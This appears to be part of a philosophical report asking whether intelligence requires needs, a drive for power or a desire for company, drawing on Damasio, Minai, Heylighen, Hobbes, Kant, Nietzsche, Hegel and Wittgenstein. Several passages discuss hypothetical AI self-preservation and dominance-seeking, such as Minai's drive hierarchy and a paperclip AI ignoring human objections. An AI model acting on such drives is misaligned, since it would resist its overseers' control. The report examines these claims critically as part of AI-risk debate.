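The enactive approach allows for cognition without living cells. *Making Sense of Sense-Making* argues that cognition requires autonomy, roughly meaning that a system's processes sustain one another, and that autopoiesis may be only one way to achieve it, so an artificial mind could qualify. In *Enactive artificial intelligence*, Froese and Ziemke (2009) propose design principles for such a mind. They allow that the lack of autonomy in existing robots might not matter to engineers, but say it matters to researchers who want accurate models of natural cognition.

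This is a large concession if intelligence means the ability to learn, reason and solve problems. A bacterium's survival depends on meeting its needs, yet it has very little intelligence, so having needs is not enough to make something intelligent. The example doesn't show whether intelligence requires needs.

### Damasio on feeling and choice

The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio argued in *Descartes' Error* (1994) that people need emotion to reason well about their own lives. Somebody who once lost money to a charming business partner may feel her stomach tighten when another charming man proposes a deal. The feeling puts her off the deal before she has worked out what is wrong with it, which leaves her fewer options to think about. Damasio based the theory partly on patients who could still reason after brain injuries but made disastrous decisions.

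*The Hard Problem of Consciousness and the Free Energy Principle* explains that, on this theory, pleasant feelings indicate that an animal's chances of surviving and reproducing are improving, and unpleasant ones that they are getting worse. The basic feelings are therefore those that reflect the state of the body, such as hunger, thirst and well-being. *The physiology of interoception and its adaptive role in consciousness* treats fear as a combination of bodily changes, including the faster heartbeat of an animal that has met a predator.

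The benefit may not come from the feeling itself. The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux describes much the same exchange of signals between brain and organs as Damasio does, but without mentioning feelings, according to *The Four Realms of Existence. A New Theory of Being Human*, a review of his book. If the signals can guide behaviour without being felt, a machine might get the same benefit from a number that falls whenever a plan resembles one that failed.

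*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) describes the view that feeling and intelligence belong to distinct but connected parts of the brain, with fear and other emotions arising in the older parts. Even so, these parts could depend on each other, just as the heart and lungs are separate organs but neither works for long without the other.

### Machines with something to lose

If feelings help animals to think, they might help machines too. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, Man and Damasio (2019) complain that researchers who define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals do not say whose goals. They recommend giving an intelligent agent in an unpredictable world the overarching goal of preserving itself. Living things preserve themselves through homeostasis, keeping conditions such as temperature and blood sugar within the range that life requires.

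Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* describes how a robot concerned for its own survival might work. Engineers would build it from soft materials full of sensors, so that it would register a cut in its "skin" as a danger to the parts underneath. A neural network would learn how outside events affected the robot's internal state. Man and Damasio expect such a robot to invent solutions that nobody had programmed. They present this as a promising way to build flexible machines, but do not claim it is the only way.

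Man, Damasio and Neven (2022), in *Need is All You Need*, tested a small version of the idea. They trained a simple neural network to recognise digits. Digits from 0 to 4 lowered its learning rate, which is how much the network changes in response to each example, and digits from 5 to 9 raised it. At regular intervals, for instance every 100 images, the program compared the current learning rate with the one the latest digit would produce. It tried both on recent images and accepted the change only if this gave more correct answers.

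The researchers then made the world unstable by repeatedly swapping the labels of two digits, so that, for example, every image of a 0 counted as a "nine" and every 9 as a "zero". With no swaps, an ordinary network with a fixed learning rate was the most accurate. With up to about ten swaps in each pass through the data, the "needy" network was only slightly behind. At 500 swaps, the ordinary network did little better than guessing, while the needy one kept improving. When stable and unstable periods alternated, the needy network raised its learning rate quickly in the unstable periods but lowered it slowly afterwards.

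This shows that adjusting one's learning rate helps in a changing world, but not that having something at stake helps. In Man and colleagues' published pseudocode, the network's guess determines whether the rate goes up or down, whatever the digit really was. A wrong guess therefore does no direct harm, and the digits do little more than prompt the network to try a higher or lower rate. A program could try both without any digits to "eat". The researchers compared their network with one that had a fixed rate and one whose rate varied at random, but not with one that tuned its rate in some ordinary way.

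### The argument from relevance

A different argument goes from the nature of problem-solving itself to the conclusion that thinking requires needs:

1. In any real situation, there is no limit to the facts a mind could consider or the things it could do.
2. It cannot examine them all. Nor can it examine each one to see whether it is safe to ignore, because that would take just as long.
3. So something must make a few of them stand out before the mind starts to reason.
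4. A fact can stand out only if it bears on something that matters.
5. Things matter only to a creature with needs of its own.
6. So only a creature with needs of its own can think about the real world.

Philosophers call the difficulty in the opening steps the frame problem, a name first used for a narrower puzzle in logic about how to state everything that an action leaves unchanged. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) illustrates the size of the problem. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each turn, and a game lasts about 60 turns, so a game could go roughly 30⁶⁰, or 4 × 10⁸⁸, ways, which is more than the number of particles in the universe. A 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could take 10²⁰⁰⁰ forms.

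A faster computer helps little with a very large search, but a good sense of which options to ignore helps a great deal. A chess player who looks eight moves ahead, with 30 options at each move, has to consider 30⁸ lines of play, or about 656 billion. A player who can tell which three moves are worth considering each time has to consider only 3⁸, or 6,561.

In 1984 the philosopher Daniel Dennett told a story about robots that lacked a sense of what is relevant. The first robot learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb, and pulls out the wagon holding the battery, but the bomb is on the wagon too. The designers build a second robot that works out the consequences of its actions before acting. It is still proving that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls when the bomb goes off. They teach a third robot to tell relevant consequences from irrelevant ones, and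 it is still outside the room listing thousands of things to ignore when the bomb goes off.

Some philosophers argue that things matter only to a creature with needs. John Haugeland complained in 1979 that the trouble with AI was that "computers don't give a damn". He thought that understanding an ordinary story about shame or courage required caring about such things, and that only a being that cared who it was could care about them. Carlos Montemayor, in *The Prospect of a Humanitarian Artificial Intelligence* (2023), also bases agency on needs, because needs direct attention to what is important. He thinks the best way to make machines share our values is to give them forms of attention that satisfy needs like ours.

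The first three steps of the argument are hard to deny, but the argument works only if we ignore the difference between two meanings of "matters". A fact can matter by affecting whether a goal is reached, as the position of a bishop matters to winning a game. It can also matter in Haugeland's sense, that somebody cares about it. A mind needs only the first kind of mattering to pick out the facts worth considering. DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero learned which moves deserved attention by playing against itself, guided only by who won, and we can explain how it learned this without supposing that it minded losing. In 2017 it beat one of the strongest conventional programs while examining roughly a thousandth as many positions per second.

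Chess is a closed world, and Haugeland's point was about stories, but Dennett's robots also count against the argument. The battery was their own energy supply, so they had a pressing need to rescue it, but that need did not help them. They lacked knowledge of which facts usually matter when rescuing a battery. Someone who knew that could rescue it for them without needing it herself, just as a lawyer can read 10,000 pages and pick out the few that affect a client's case.

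### Mitchell's doubts about "pure" intelligence

Of three writers who have applied ideas of this kind to AI, Mitchell (2021) is the most cautious. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* describes the belief that intelligence is all in the brain as a fallacy. The parts of the brain that control thought have rich connections to those that control sensation and movement, and many abstract ideas seem to rest on bodily ones, as when people speak of grasping a point. Mitchell also reports the theory that emotions and social biases, often regarded as obstacles to reason, help to make intelligence possible.

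Mitchell thinks that Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that turns the Earth into paperclips relies on a mistaken picture of intelligence, one that combines superhuman ability with a lack of basic common sense. She writes that nothing in psychology or neuroscience supports the possibility of separating "pure rationality" from emotion and culture. She concludes more cautiously that it is "not at all clear" whether intelligence can be separated from things like emotions, desires and a sense of self, and she lists this as an open question.

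Psychology and neuroscience mostly study creatures that evolved to have both intelligence and bodily needs and feelings, so their failure to find a purely rational mind is weak evidence that none could exist. Some of Mitchell's case is also out of date. She listed conversation among the things that are easy for people but had proved hardest for machines, and language models now converse fluently without a body. The paperclip story also doesn't require an AI that lacks common sense, since an AI could understand people's objections without caring about them.

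### Minai's argument that general intelligence needs drives

The engineer Ali Minai goes much further in *Bounded Alignment* (2025), which says that perception, thought, behaviour and drives form the core of an intelligent agent. He argues that an agent without curiosity, a sense of self-preservation or a need to achieve its own goals could not succeed in a complicated and dangerous world. In any generally intelligent agent, he argues, the drives form a hierarchy with self-preservation near the bottom, and this gives rise to others "such as risk avoidance, dominance-seeking, etc." In humans, the hierarchy extends to ambition and the desire for social approval.

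In Minai's examples, a robot waiter or nursing-home attendant would have to cope with endless situations that its designers had not foreseen. If it could not set its own sub-goals and act without waiting for instructions, it would be worse than useless. Minai concludes that nobody can build a machine that is both this capable and perfectly obedient, and that we should expect AI to behave about as well as decent people and trained animals.

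Minai's conclusion comes partly from his definition. He defines general intelligence as the ability of an autonomous agent to exploit its environment in almost any situation, and he adds that the agent does so "on its own behalf". Anything that meets this definition has interests of its own. But a system might solve every problem people gave it and do nothing on its own behalf. Minai would have to say that it lacked general intelligence, and someone who called it intelligent would be disagreeing with him about what the term means.

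Minai's examples support initiative better than they support dominance. A good waiter notices an empty glass without being told, which does not require a higher rank than the customers. Minai gives no argument that self-preservation leads to dominance-seeking. He also expects artificial agents to differ greatly from animals in their bodies, their needs and the dangers they face, and to lack animal ties of kinship. If their circumstances are that different, we have little reason to assume that self-preservation would lead them to seek rank as it led our ancestors to.

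### Heylighen on borrowed values

Heylighen starts from autopoiesis and the relevance argument but does not fully agree with Minai. He accepts that intelligence requires some built-in way of valuing things. In animals, he says, this consists of many "vicarious selectors", a term he takes from the psychologist Donald Campbell. These steer an animal away from harmful behaviour that natural selection would otherwise eliminate by killing the animal. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry that might be poisonous, and the sight of a thorn bush makes it change course before it feels any pain.

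Language models have no such history, but Heylighen thinks they have acquired a sense of relevance in another way. They learn to predict what comes next in human writing, and what people write depends on what they think is true, useful and decent. When a model continues a text, it therefore goes straight to the few continuations a person might find sensible, without searching the 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible answers. He argues that a model asked to design a system that makes as many paperclips as possible will not suggest using human flesh, because nothing in its training makes that a plausible next step.

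Heylighen says that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to language models, because they learn their knowledge and values together from the same texts. He also says that they have no drive to survive or dominate, since they do not maintain themselves. If the power fails, the model stops, and the data centre's staff deal with the problem. He calls such systems "allotelic", meaning that their goals come from someone else. He makes an exception for AI agents that could copy themselves without human help, because selection might then give them interests of their own.

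The first of these conclusions is less damaging to Bostrom than it sounds, because he claims that almost any combination of intelligence and goals is possible. Showing that one way of building AI produces a particular combination does not refute that claim. Heylighen needs to show that no other way could work. He argues that an AI with one overriding goal would have to examine every obstacle to it, from termites to sunspots, and could never finish. But an agent can protect itself against trouble without listing everything that might go wrong. People save money because they cannot foresee what they will need it for. Similarly, a limited mind has more reason to gather general-purpose resources when the future is hard to predict.

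Heylighen's conclusion about dominance also has a gap. He shows that language models did not get a desire for power from natural selection or from having to maintain a body. But if they can acquire a sense of relevance from human writing, they might also acquire desires for power or companionship from it. Typical public documents do condemn murder and theft, as he says, but people have also written many novels about ambition and loneliness. A model trained on human writing learns to predict both what a decent adviser would say next and what a character like Macbeth would say.

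Language models are a serious problem for the view that only creatures with needs can think. A model can pick out what is relevant to a recipe or a divorce without ever having been hungry or married. A defender of the view could reply that the people who wrote the model's training texts had needs, so need is still the source of its intelligence. That would be a claim about where the intelligence came from, and it would not require the model to have any needs now.

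### From something mattering to survival, power and company

Even if a mind must have something that matters to it, that need not be its own survival. Pacific salmon stop eating, swim up a river, spawn and die, because natural selection favours staying alive only as far as it helps to leave descendants. Weber and Varela themselves quote Jonas as saying that mere survival is an inadequate standard for judging life. An artificial mind might care most about finishing a proof or curing a patient, and look after itself only to get that done, as the coffee robot does.

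A mind has to exist before it can care about anything, but needing something is different from wanting it. A house plant needs water but probably does not want it, and will live for years if its owner waters it. An AI likewise needs electricity, but it need not care about the supply as long as people maintain it.

A creature that wants to survive also wants power in the broad sense of being able to get food and avoid danger, but it does not necessarily want influence over others. Heylighen traces the drive for dominance to competition for scarce resources, and says pecking orders arise when animals that compete in this way live in groups. A garden spider has to catch flies, mend its web and hide from birds. It can starve, so it has as much at stake as any ape, but high rank among spiders would not bring it more flies.

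Having a vulnerable body only partly explains the need to belong. A spider has bodily needs too, but it does not want company except briefly to mate. Human beings are different partly because a human baby cannot live without other people, and adults have mostly depended on one another for food and protection. The need to belong makes sense in a creature that cannot meet its bodily needs alone.

Man and Damasio seem to recognise that having a body that can be hurt does not guarantee concern for others. When they consider whether a self-preserving robot would be dangerous, they suggest two rules for it, according to Science News: feel good and feel empathy. The rule about empathy would be unnecessary if such a body guaranteed concern. Even empathy might not make a robot want company, because a robot that felt bad whenever someone nearby was in pain might prefer to live alone.

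## The view that thought and action are driven by a desire for power

A creature that needs food and safety has a reason to want some power, but only as a means of getting them. Some philosophers have tied the desire for power more closely to the mind. Thomas Hobbes thought that nobody could think well without a strong desire for power. Immanuel Kant thought that human talents would have remained undeveloped without ambition and greed. Friedrich Nietzsche thought that everything people do expresses a "will to power". If any of them is right about minds in general, Pinker is wrong to treat the desire for power as specific to one primate species.

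### Hobbes on thoughts as the scouts of desire

In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes argues that some people have more "wit" than others because their passions differ. Wit, for him, includes a lively imagination, which he calls fancy, and good judgement. If the differences in wit came from the brain or the sense organs, he argues, people would differ as much in sight and hearing as they do in wit, but they differ much less. He says the passions vary with people's bodies and upbringing.

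Hobbes holds that the passions that matter most are the desires for power, riches, knowledge and honour. He reduces them all to the desire for power, because riches, knowledge and honour are "but several sorts of power". He thinks a man who cares little for any of them may be harmless but cannot have much imagination or judgement, because thoughts serve desires as "scouts and spies" that find the way to whatever a person wants. Someone with weak passions is therefore dull, and someone equally passionate about everything cannot concentrate.

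Hobbes's argument about the senses is weak, since brains could differ in ways that affect reasoning but not eyesight. His comparison of thoughts to scouts is better. He describes people who start to say something but follow every thought that occurs to them until they are lost in digressions, and a thinker does need something to keep his thoughts on course. But any lasting goal could do this, not only a desire for power. Wanting to count sand, for example, could keep the sand-counter's thoughts on finding better ways to count it.

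Hobbes's claim that good thinking takes a desire for power depends on his broad definition of a man's power as his "present means to obtain some future apparent good". Strength, eloquence, good looks, money and good luck all count, and so do friends, because they are "strengths united". In this sense, anyone who wants anything in the future has a use for power. The claim then means little more than that a thinker must want something and so has a reason to want the means to it. Hume would have agreed that reason needs a passion to serve, but he did not say that it had to be a desire for power.

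The definition also makes it too easy to reduce other desires to a desire for power. A painting may be a good investment, but someone who buys it to look at does not necessarily want an investment. Knowledge is a means to many things, but people also study geometry because they find it interesting. Hobbes calls the sciences "small powers" because hardly anyone can recognise them in another person, so a student who mainly wanted power would do better to choose a different subject.

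Hobbes's most famous remark on the subject, in the chapter after the definition, is that people in general have a "restless desire of power after power" that ends only when they die. He explains that even people who do not hope for greater pleasures and could be content with moderate power cannot be sure of keeping what they have unless they get more. A king secures his rule at home with laws and abroad with wars, then turns to something else, such as fame, sensual pleasure or admiration for his skill in some art.

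This is an early version of instrumental convergence, and it depends on circumstances in the same way, since an agent whose present means were safe would not have this reason to seek more. Hobbes adds that people who love ease or knowledge tend to accept a ruler because they want protection and leisure. So some people whose desire for knowledge he counts as a desire for power would gladly let someone else rule.

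### Kant on rivalry as the spur to reason

Kant's *Idea for a Universal History from a Cosmopolitan Point of View* (1784) is concerned more with how a whole species learns to think than with how desires direct a person's thoughts. Kant says that reason does not work by instinct but needs trial, practice and instruction, and that one person would have to live extremely long to learn to use it fully. Human reason can therefore develop fully only over many generations, each of which teaches the next.

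Kant thinks that people would not make this effort without what he calls their "unsocial sociability". They are drawn to society because they feel they amount to more there than alone. But each also wants everything to go his own way, and expects the others to resist because he knows he is inclined to resist them. This opposition overcomes his laziness. "Vainglory, lust for power, and avarice" drive him to win a rank among people "whom he cannot tolerate but from whom he cannot withdraw". Without these qualities, people would have lived like the shepherds of Arcadia, contented and affectionate, but with all their talents undeveloped. Kant compares people to trees in a forest, which grow tall and straight because each has to reach past its neighbours for light, while a tree standing alone grows crooked.

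This argument involves a desire for company as well as power. If people did not want company, they could avoid their rivals by moving away, and if they did not care who got their way, they would have little to compete over.

Kant's claim comes closest to the developmental one of the four claims of necessity, but it is about the history of a species rather than the upbringing of each child. It also reverses the argument that competition would give AI systems a drive for dominance, because Kant starts with creatures that already have the drive and uses it to explain how they became clever. Even if he is right, those who come later can have the cleverness without the drive. A student can learn calculus, for example, without sharing Newton's and Leibniz's strong concern over who invented it.

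Kant offers little historical evidence. He assumes that nature does nothing in vain, so all of a creature's natural capacities must be meant to develop fully in the end. He says he wants only to suggest a thread that might guide historians, not to replace their work. *Kant's Fourth Proposition* (2009) explains that "idea" in the title of Kant's essay is a technical term for a concept that reason itself supplies to direct inquiry.

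Someone who does not believe in nature's purposes can still think that rivalry makes people develop their talents. It often does, but Kant's essay also mentions other causes. He says that human beings have hands but no horns, claws or fangs, so they had to work out for themselves how to get food, shelter and protection. They would have needed to do this even if they had never competed with one another. Kant also says that rivalry can hold reason back. He complains that rulers have no money left for education because they have committed it all to future wars, and he thinks that ambition does the most good where laws restrain it.

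Nor does an opponent have to want anything like rank, as AlphaZero's training against itself shows.

Kant allowed that reason could develop in other ways than it does in humans. In a note to the essay, he says that we know nothing about the nature of those who live on other planets, and that perhaps each of them can fulfil his destiny within a single lifetime.

### What Nietzsche meant by the will to power

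Nietzsche's claim covers every human action, including those of people who seem to have no ambition. But he never set it out as a theory. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nietzsche* describes his remarks on psychology as scattered and fragmentary, so scholars have to reconstruct any system behind them. The philosopher Tom Stern argues that nobody can reconstruct a system from Nietzsche's remarks on drives because they do not fit together, but Paul Katsafanas, a philosopher at Boston University, thinks they do.

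According to Katsafanas's *The Problem of Normative Authority in Kant, Hegel, and Nietzsche*, Nietzsche used the word "power" in a special sense, in which to will power is to continually seek and overcome resistance to one's ends. In a notebook, Nietzsche wrote that the will is "never satisfied unless it has opponents and resistance". A marathon runner, for example, chooses to run 26 miles because it is hard. Running 26 feet would not interest her, but she does not attempt 200 miles because she does not want to fail. Chess players similarly look for opponents who are about as good as they are, or slightly better.

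A person who wills power in this sense must also want something else. The runner's tiredness is an obstacle only because she wants to finish the race. Katsafanas therefore calls power a "higher-order" aim, which affects how people pursue their other goals and does not compete with them.

The argument that all human beings have this aim depends on what Nietzsche meant by a drive. So far in this report, "drive" has meant a lasting disposition to seek some kind of outcome. A Nietzschean drive is a disposition to engage in some kind of *activity*. An aggressive drive, for example, inclines a man to quarrel. Whom he quarrels with is largely a matter of chance, and winning one quarrel does not satisfy him for long. Katsafanas (2013), in *Nietzsche's Philosophical Psychology*, adds that drives lead people to look for opportunities as well as respond to them, sometimes by distorting what they perceive,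 as when a quarrelsome man hears an insult in a harmless remark.

The argument then goes as follows:

1. Drives motivate all human actions.
2. A drive disposes a person to keep up an activity, not to reach a final result.
3. Keeping up an activity means continually meeting and overcoming resistance to it.
4. So a person who acts from a drive aims to meet and overcome resistance, as well as to achieve some particular goal.
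5. To have this aim is to will power, in Nietzsche's sense.
6. So every human action aims at power.

Katsafanas (2018) himself defends a similar view in *Constitutivism about Practical Reasons*. He holds that overcoming resistance is a "constitutive aim" of action, which means that every action has this aim and that having it is part of what makes something an action. In his example, someone who moves chess pieces according to the rules but doesn't try to win or draw is not really playing chess. If action is like this, willing power is part of what acting is, which is a much closer link between the two than in Hobbes or Kant.

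Katsafanas thinks this aim has only a slight influence on most actions, and that it matters because it is always there. He does not claim that people know they have it. Even a man who values contentment and avoids every challenge has the aim, he thinks, though in a conflicted or half-hearted form.

### Whether all human action aims at power

Katsafanas admits that it is "no small claim" that drives motivate everything people do. Someone who takes an aspirin seems to want her headache to stop, and would be just as pleased if it stopped by itself. That ordinary desire explains why she takes it. Katsafanas could answer that she aims at overcoming resistance half-heartedly or without realising it. But if both seeking and avoiding difficulties show this aim, it is hard to imagine any behaviour that would count against his claim. He says that findings about human motivation support his account.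 They would help answer this objection if they could distinguish people who have the aim half-heartedly from people who don't have it.

Meeting resistance also doesn't imply aiming at it. Walking wears out shoes, but people don't usually walk in order to wear them out. Katsafanas tries to justify the inference by pointing out that a drive makes people seek new objects for their activity, and that new objects bring new resistance. This fits the marathon runner, who would refuse a lift to the finishing line, but not a man who loves eating and would be delighted if every meal arrived without any effort.

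A reviewer of *The Nietzschean Self*, a later book by Katsafanas, called the claim that all human action aims at overcoming resistance "rather incredible". *Normativity and the will to power* (Huddleston, 2016) also questions whether actions have a constitutive aim of this kind. Philosophers who think action has some built-in aim or principle disagree about what it is. David Velleman proposes understanding what one is doing, while Christine Korsgaard proposes obedience to Kant's moral law. The most modest version is that acting is only taking the means to one's ends, which would apply equally to the coffee robot.

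### Whether a differently built agent would aim at power

Even if the argument works for human beings, it may not work for other agents. David Enoch objects to all theories of this type. He argues that an agent could avoid the supposed aim of action by engaging in "shmaction", his term for something very similar that lacks the aim. Katsafanas illustrates the objection with chess. Two players who decide to let rooks move diagonally are no longer playing chess, so they have not broken its rules.

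Katsafanas replies that by "action" he means any intentional activity, so the agent has nothing similar to do instead. But he accepts that Enoch would be right if the aim belonged only to some richer kind of agency, which an agent could do without. He also accuses Velleman and Korsgaard of defending a thin idea of action early in their arguments and relying on a richer one later.

The same objection applies to his own argument. He derives the aim of overcoming resistance from the structure of *human* motivation, particularly Nietzschean drives. A machine could pursue a goal by comparing the likely results of its options, without being disposed to continue any activity for its own sake. The coffee robot would do best with an empty street, and the sand-counter would lose nothing if it found that somebody had already counted the sand correctly. If these machines act at all, they act without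 aiming at power in Nietzsche's sense. If they do not act, the argument does not apply to them, and they might still be very good at solving problems.

A machine with Nietzschean drives would not necessarily want to rule anyone. Nietzsche's examples of willing power include pursuing knowledge, making art, playing sport and writing novels, all of which a person could do alone, except perhaps some sports. Psychologists would probably put a runner's enjoyment of difficulty under the achievement motive, not the power motive. When Nietzsche wrote that every drive is "a kind of lust to rule", he was writing about one drive ruling the other drives within the same person.

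Nietzsche also disagreed with the view, which Minai holds, that self-preservation is the most basic drive. He thought that a wish merely to preserve oneself was a symptom of distress, and that the will to power often leads people to risk their lives.

An agent of Nietzsche's kind, which enjoys overcoming resistance, might even dislike having too much power in the broad sense. An agent that wants power as a means would welcome absolute power, but Nietzsche's agent would have no resistance left to overcome, just as a chess player who could win every game at will would have nobody worth playing. Such an agent could still be a threat to us, because it might choose to overcome our resistance.

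### Kant's rational beings without human inclinations

Kant tried to describe a will that reason alone can move, which Hobbes and Nietzsche would have thought impossible. Katsafanas's *Nietzsche and Kant on the Will* contrasts Kant with Nietzsche on this point. On a standard reading of Nietzsche, actions come from a chaotic mixture of drives, most of them unconscious. Kant held that impulses affect the will but do not determine it, because a self-conscious agent can hold back and decide which of them to act on.

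Kant argued that a rational will must regard itself as the author of its own principles, "independently of alien influences", which for him included its own inclinations. Its basic principle must therefore apply whatever one wants, so it cannot have the form "do this if you want that". Kant's version is to act only on a principle that one could also will as a law for everybody.

Kant gives the example of someone looking after money for a man who has since died, with no record of the deposit. He says that a principle allowing everyone to deny deposits that nobody can prove would destroy itself, because people would stop making deposits. To follow this reasoning, a person has to understand what a deposit is, but doesn't have to want power over the heirs or friendship with them.

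In Kant's view, ambition and greed drove the human species to develop its reason, but they are not part of reason itself. These claims are consistent because only the first is about how reason developed.

The German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel raised a different objection to Kant's account, arguing that keeping the money is contradictory only if we already assume that property ought to exist. Without an assumption like this, Kant's test rules out nothing. Kantians reply, as Katsafanas notes, that the contradiction arises because the dishonest man's principle would no longer get him what he wants if everyone followed it, which is true whether or not property ought to exist. If Hegel is right, a being with reason but no inclinations would have no grounds for choosing between returning the money and keeping it. It would have to care about something before it could decide, but it could care about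 people keeping what they own without wanting power or company for itself.

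## The view that thinking requires a community

Kant's rational being works out its duty by itself, but other philosophers have argued that nobody could reason alone, because having thoughts at all depends on interacting with other thinkers. If they are right, having a mind involves having a place among others, and Bryson may have been too quick to say that a mind need not seek acceptance by any group.

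People who argue that thinking requires a community often start with Aristotle. In the *Politics* he argued that the city comes before the individual, as a whole comes before its parts, because an isolated person cannot meet his own needs. Nature has therefore given everyone a social instinct, he said, and anyone who cannot live in society, or does not need to, must be "either a beast or a god". The god he described in the *Metaphysics* is an intellect that needs nobody and thinks eternally about its own thinking. In the *Nicomachean Ethics* he said that a wise man can also think by himself, though perhaps better with colleagues. So Aristotle held that people need company because they are not self-sufficient, not because they think.

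Later philosophers have questioned whether a solitary thinker is possible at all. Their arguments could support any of three conclusions:

- A thinker must have learned from others.
- A thinker must take part in practices shared with others, such as giving reasons and correcting mistakes.
- A thinker must want to belong.

Only the last of these makes a desire necessary. Someone whose country is under occupation may learn the soldiers' language, bargain with them and accept their corrections of his grammar, while wishing that they would all go home. He has learned from them and takes part in their practices, but he does not want to be one of them. (He probably wants to belong somewhere else, but he doesn't need that desire to follow what the soldiers are saying.)

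### Hegel on the desire for recognition

Hegel does argue for a desire. In *The Phenomenology of Mind* (1807) he claims that a being can be fully conscious of itself only if another such being recognises it. The argument is notoriously hard to follow, but it goes roughly like this:

1. To be conscious of oneself is to be conscious of oneself as distinct from other things. The bare thought "I am I" is empty.
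2. A living being first asserts itself against other things by desiring and consuming them. When it eats an apple, it proves to itself that the apple had no independence.
3. This satisfaction does not last. It depended on there being an apple, and when the apple is gone the desire returns and needs another.
4. Lasting satisfaction requires something that can give way of its own accord and still be there afterwards.
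5. Only another self-conscious being can do this, by acknowledging the first.
6. So self-consciousness "attains its satisfaction only in another self-consciousness".

In *The Phenomenology of Mind*, Hegel then describes what happens when two such beings meet and each wants recognition without giving any. They fight, and each risks his life to show that he is more than a living thing. If one dies, the survivor has nobody to recognise him. If one surrenders, he becomes the other's bondsman, but the master still lacks the recognition he wanted. For Hegel, recognition has to be mutual, and the master is recognised only by a dependent whom he does not recognise in return. The bondsman, who must hold back his own desires and work on things, finds his own thought in what he makes and gains "a mind of his own".

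The desire for recognition resembles two desires that psychologists measure. Like the power motive, it is a desire to affect another person, and like the need to belong, it is satisfied only by free acceptance. If Hegel is right, a self-conscious machine would want recognition for its own sake, and merely conquering us would not satisfy it.

The second step is the weakest. A robot that plans a route has to track where its body is and which changes it has caused, and this lets it distinguish itself from everything else without wanting to consume anything. Hegel could reply that the robot only has information about a body and does not know itself as a free subject. If so, his argument concerns a special kind of self-awareness, and a mind might be intelligent without it.

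Hegel's own story also raises a doubt about how much recognition a mind needs. The master never gets the recognition he wanted, yet he still thinks well enough to run a household. The bondsman makes more progress, although the master does not accept him as an equal. Hegel insists that fear and service were necessary for this progress, so the bondsman needed another person, but not that person's acceptance.

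### Wittgenstein on being right and seeming right

Ludwig Wittgenstein begins his argument in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) by asking what it takes to follow a rule. A teacher shows a pupil how to add 2 repeatedly. The pupil does well until he reaches 1,000, then writes 1,004, 1,008 and 1,012. When the teacher objects, the pupil sincerely says that he is going on in the same way. All the examples he has seen fit both his rule and the teacher's.

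Saul Kripke, an American philosopher, made the puzzle sharper in a 1982 book on Wittgenstein. He invented an operation called "quus":

*x* quus *y* = *x* + *y*, if both numbers are less than 57

*x* quus *y* = 5, in all other cases

Suppose a man has never added a number as large as 57. His past answers fit both addition and quus, a function that matches addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. If someone now asks him for 68 + 57, those answers don't settle whether 125 or 5 is right for him. A memorised rule such as "count both heaps together" doesn't settle it either, because he might have meant something equally odd by "count". Nor does his inclination to say 125, since people are often inclined to give wrong answers.

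Kripke took Wittgenstein to conclude that no fact about a person considered alone makes one answer to an addition problem right. We say that somebody means addition by "plus" when his answers agree with ours often enough, and we correct him when they don't. Without other people, there would be no difference between following a rule and thinking one is following it.

Wittgenstein gives the example of a man who writes "S" in his diary whenever he has a certain private sensation. If he misremembers the sensation, nothing will reveal the mistake. Whatever seems right to him will be right, so "right" has no meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Private Language* points out that Wittgenstein's target was a language that nobody else could possibly understand, not a secret code, which other people could in principle decipher. Some readers think he also showed that language must actually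 be social, not just potentially so. Philosophers have argued about this "community view" since 1954.

The usual test case is a lifelong Robinson Crusoe. The blog post *A Lifelong Crusoe and Wittgenstein's Private Language Argument* (2011) quotes the philosopher Mark Addis, who describes him as someone isolated from birth who has devised a language for his own purposes. Most philosophers think such a person is possible. But *Wittgenstein's Private Language Arguments* notes that Crusoe, like the diarist, has only his memory and senses to rely on. If the diarist cannot tell being right from seeming right, it is not obvious how Crusoe can.

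Crusoe has an advantage, though, because his words are about things outside him. If he counts twelve coconuts but finds only eleven in the store, something has gone wrong, however sure he was of his counting. A defender of the community view could answer that this reveals a mistake only if Crusoe was already counting, and not following some rule like quus. Kripke himself was willing to call Crusoe a rule-follower, because we can apply our own tests to him and so include him in our community in thought. That seems to concede most of what the objector wanted, since Crusoe needs no actual company if it is enough that other people *could* judge his counting.

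Another problem for the community view is that a whole community can be wrong. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Ludwig Wittgenstein’s Private Language Argument* (2014) gives the example of everyone agreeing that a shiny yellow metal is gold when it is really fool's gold. If agreement settled what counts as gold, they could not all be mistaken. The best reply is probably that people need to agree on how to test for gold, not on every result, so a better test can overturn what everybody believed.

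Even if the community view is correct, it requires members of a community to correct one another, not to like one another. A boy who dislikes his teacher and classmates can still learn from them that 1,004 is wrong. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) describes artificial agents that began with no language and developed signals because they had a task to coordinate. They used the signals consistently, in ways that others could check. The paper leaves open whether the agents were following rules or only behaving as if they were. Either way, they had a practical reason to coordinate, which is different from wanting to belong to a group.

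### Davidson on why thought takes two

The American philosopher Donald Davidson went further than Wittgenstein. He argued that no creature could have beliefs or intentions, let alone a language, unless it had communicated with another. His argument, which he called triangulation, can be set out in six steps:

1. What a simple thought is about depends on what usually causes it.
2. Every response has a whole chain of causes. When a dog's mouth waters at the sound of a bell, the chain includes the bell, the vibrating air and the nerves in the dog's ears.
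3. Nothing about the dog alone makes the bell, and not the air or the nerves, the thing it is responding to.
4. If a second creature responds to the same bell and also to the dog, the two chains meet at the bell, and this makes the bell the object of both responses.
5. To have a thought about the bell, a creature must also understand that it could be wrong. The possibility of error arises when the other creature's reactions do not match the bell as expected.
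6. Creatures can grasp this only if they can talk to each other, so a creature that has never communicated has no thoughts.

Davidson did not think triangulation was enough for thought. Some monkeys have different alarm calls for snakes, eagles and lions, and other monkeys respond by running, hiding or climbing a tree. These monkeys triangulate, but he denied that they have beliefs.

Davidson also rejected Kripke's idea that a speaker has to do as others do. If the last two people on Earth spoke Sherpa and English, they could learn to understand each other without either adopting the other's language. Each needs an interpreter, but the interpreter need not be a friend, since two generals negotiating a surrender also have to understand each other very well. His argument therefore supports the conclusion that thinkers must interact with one another, but not that they must enjoy it.

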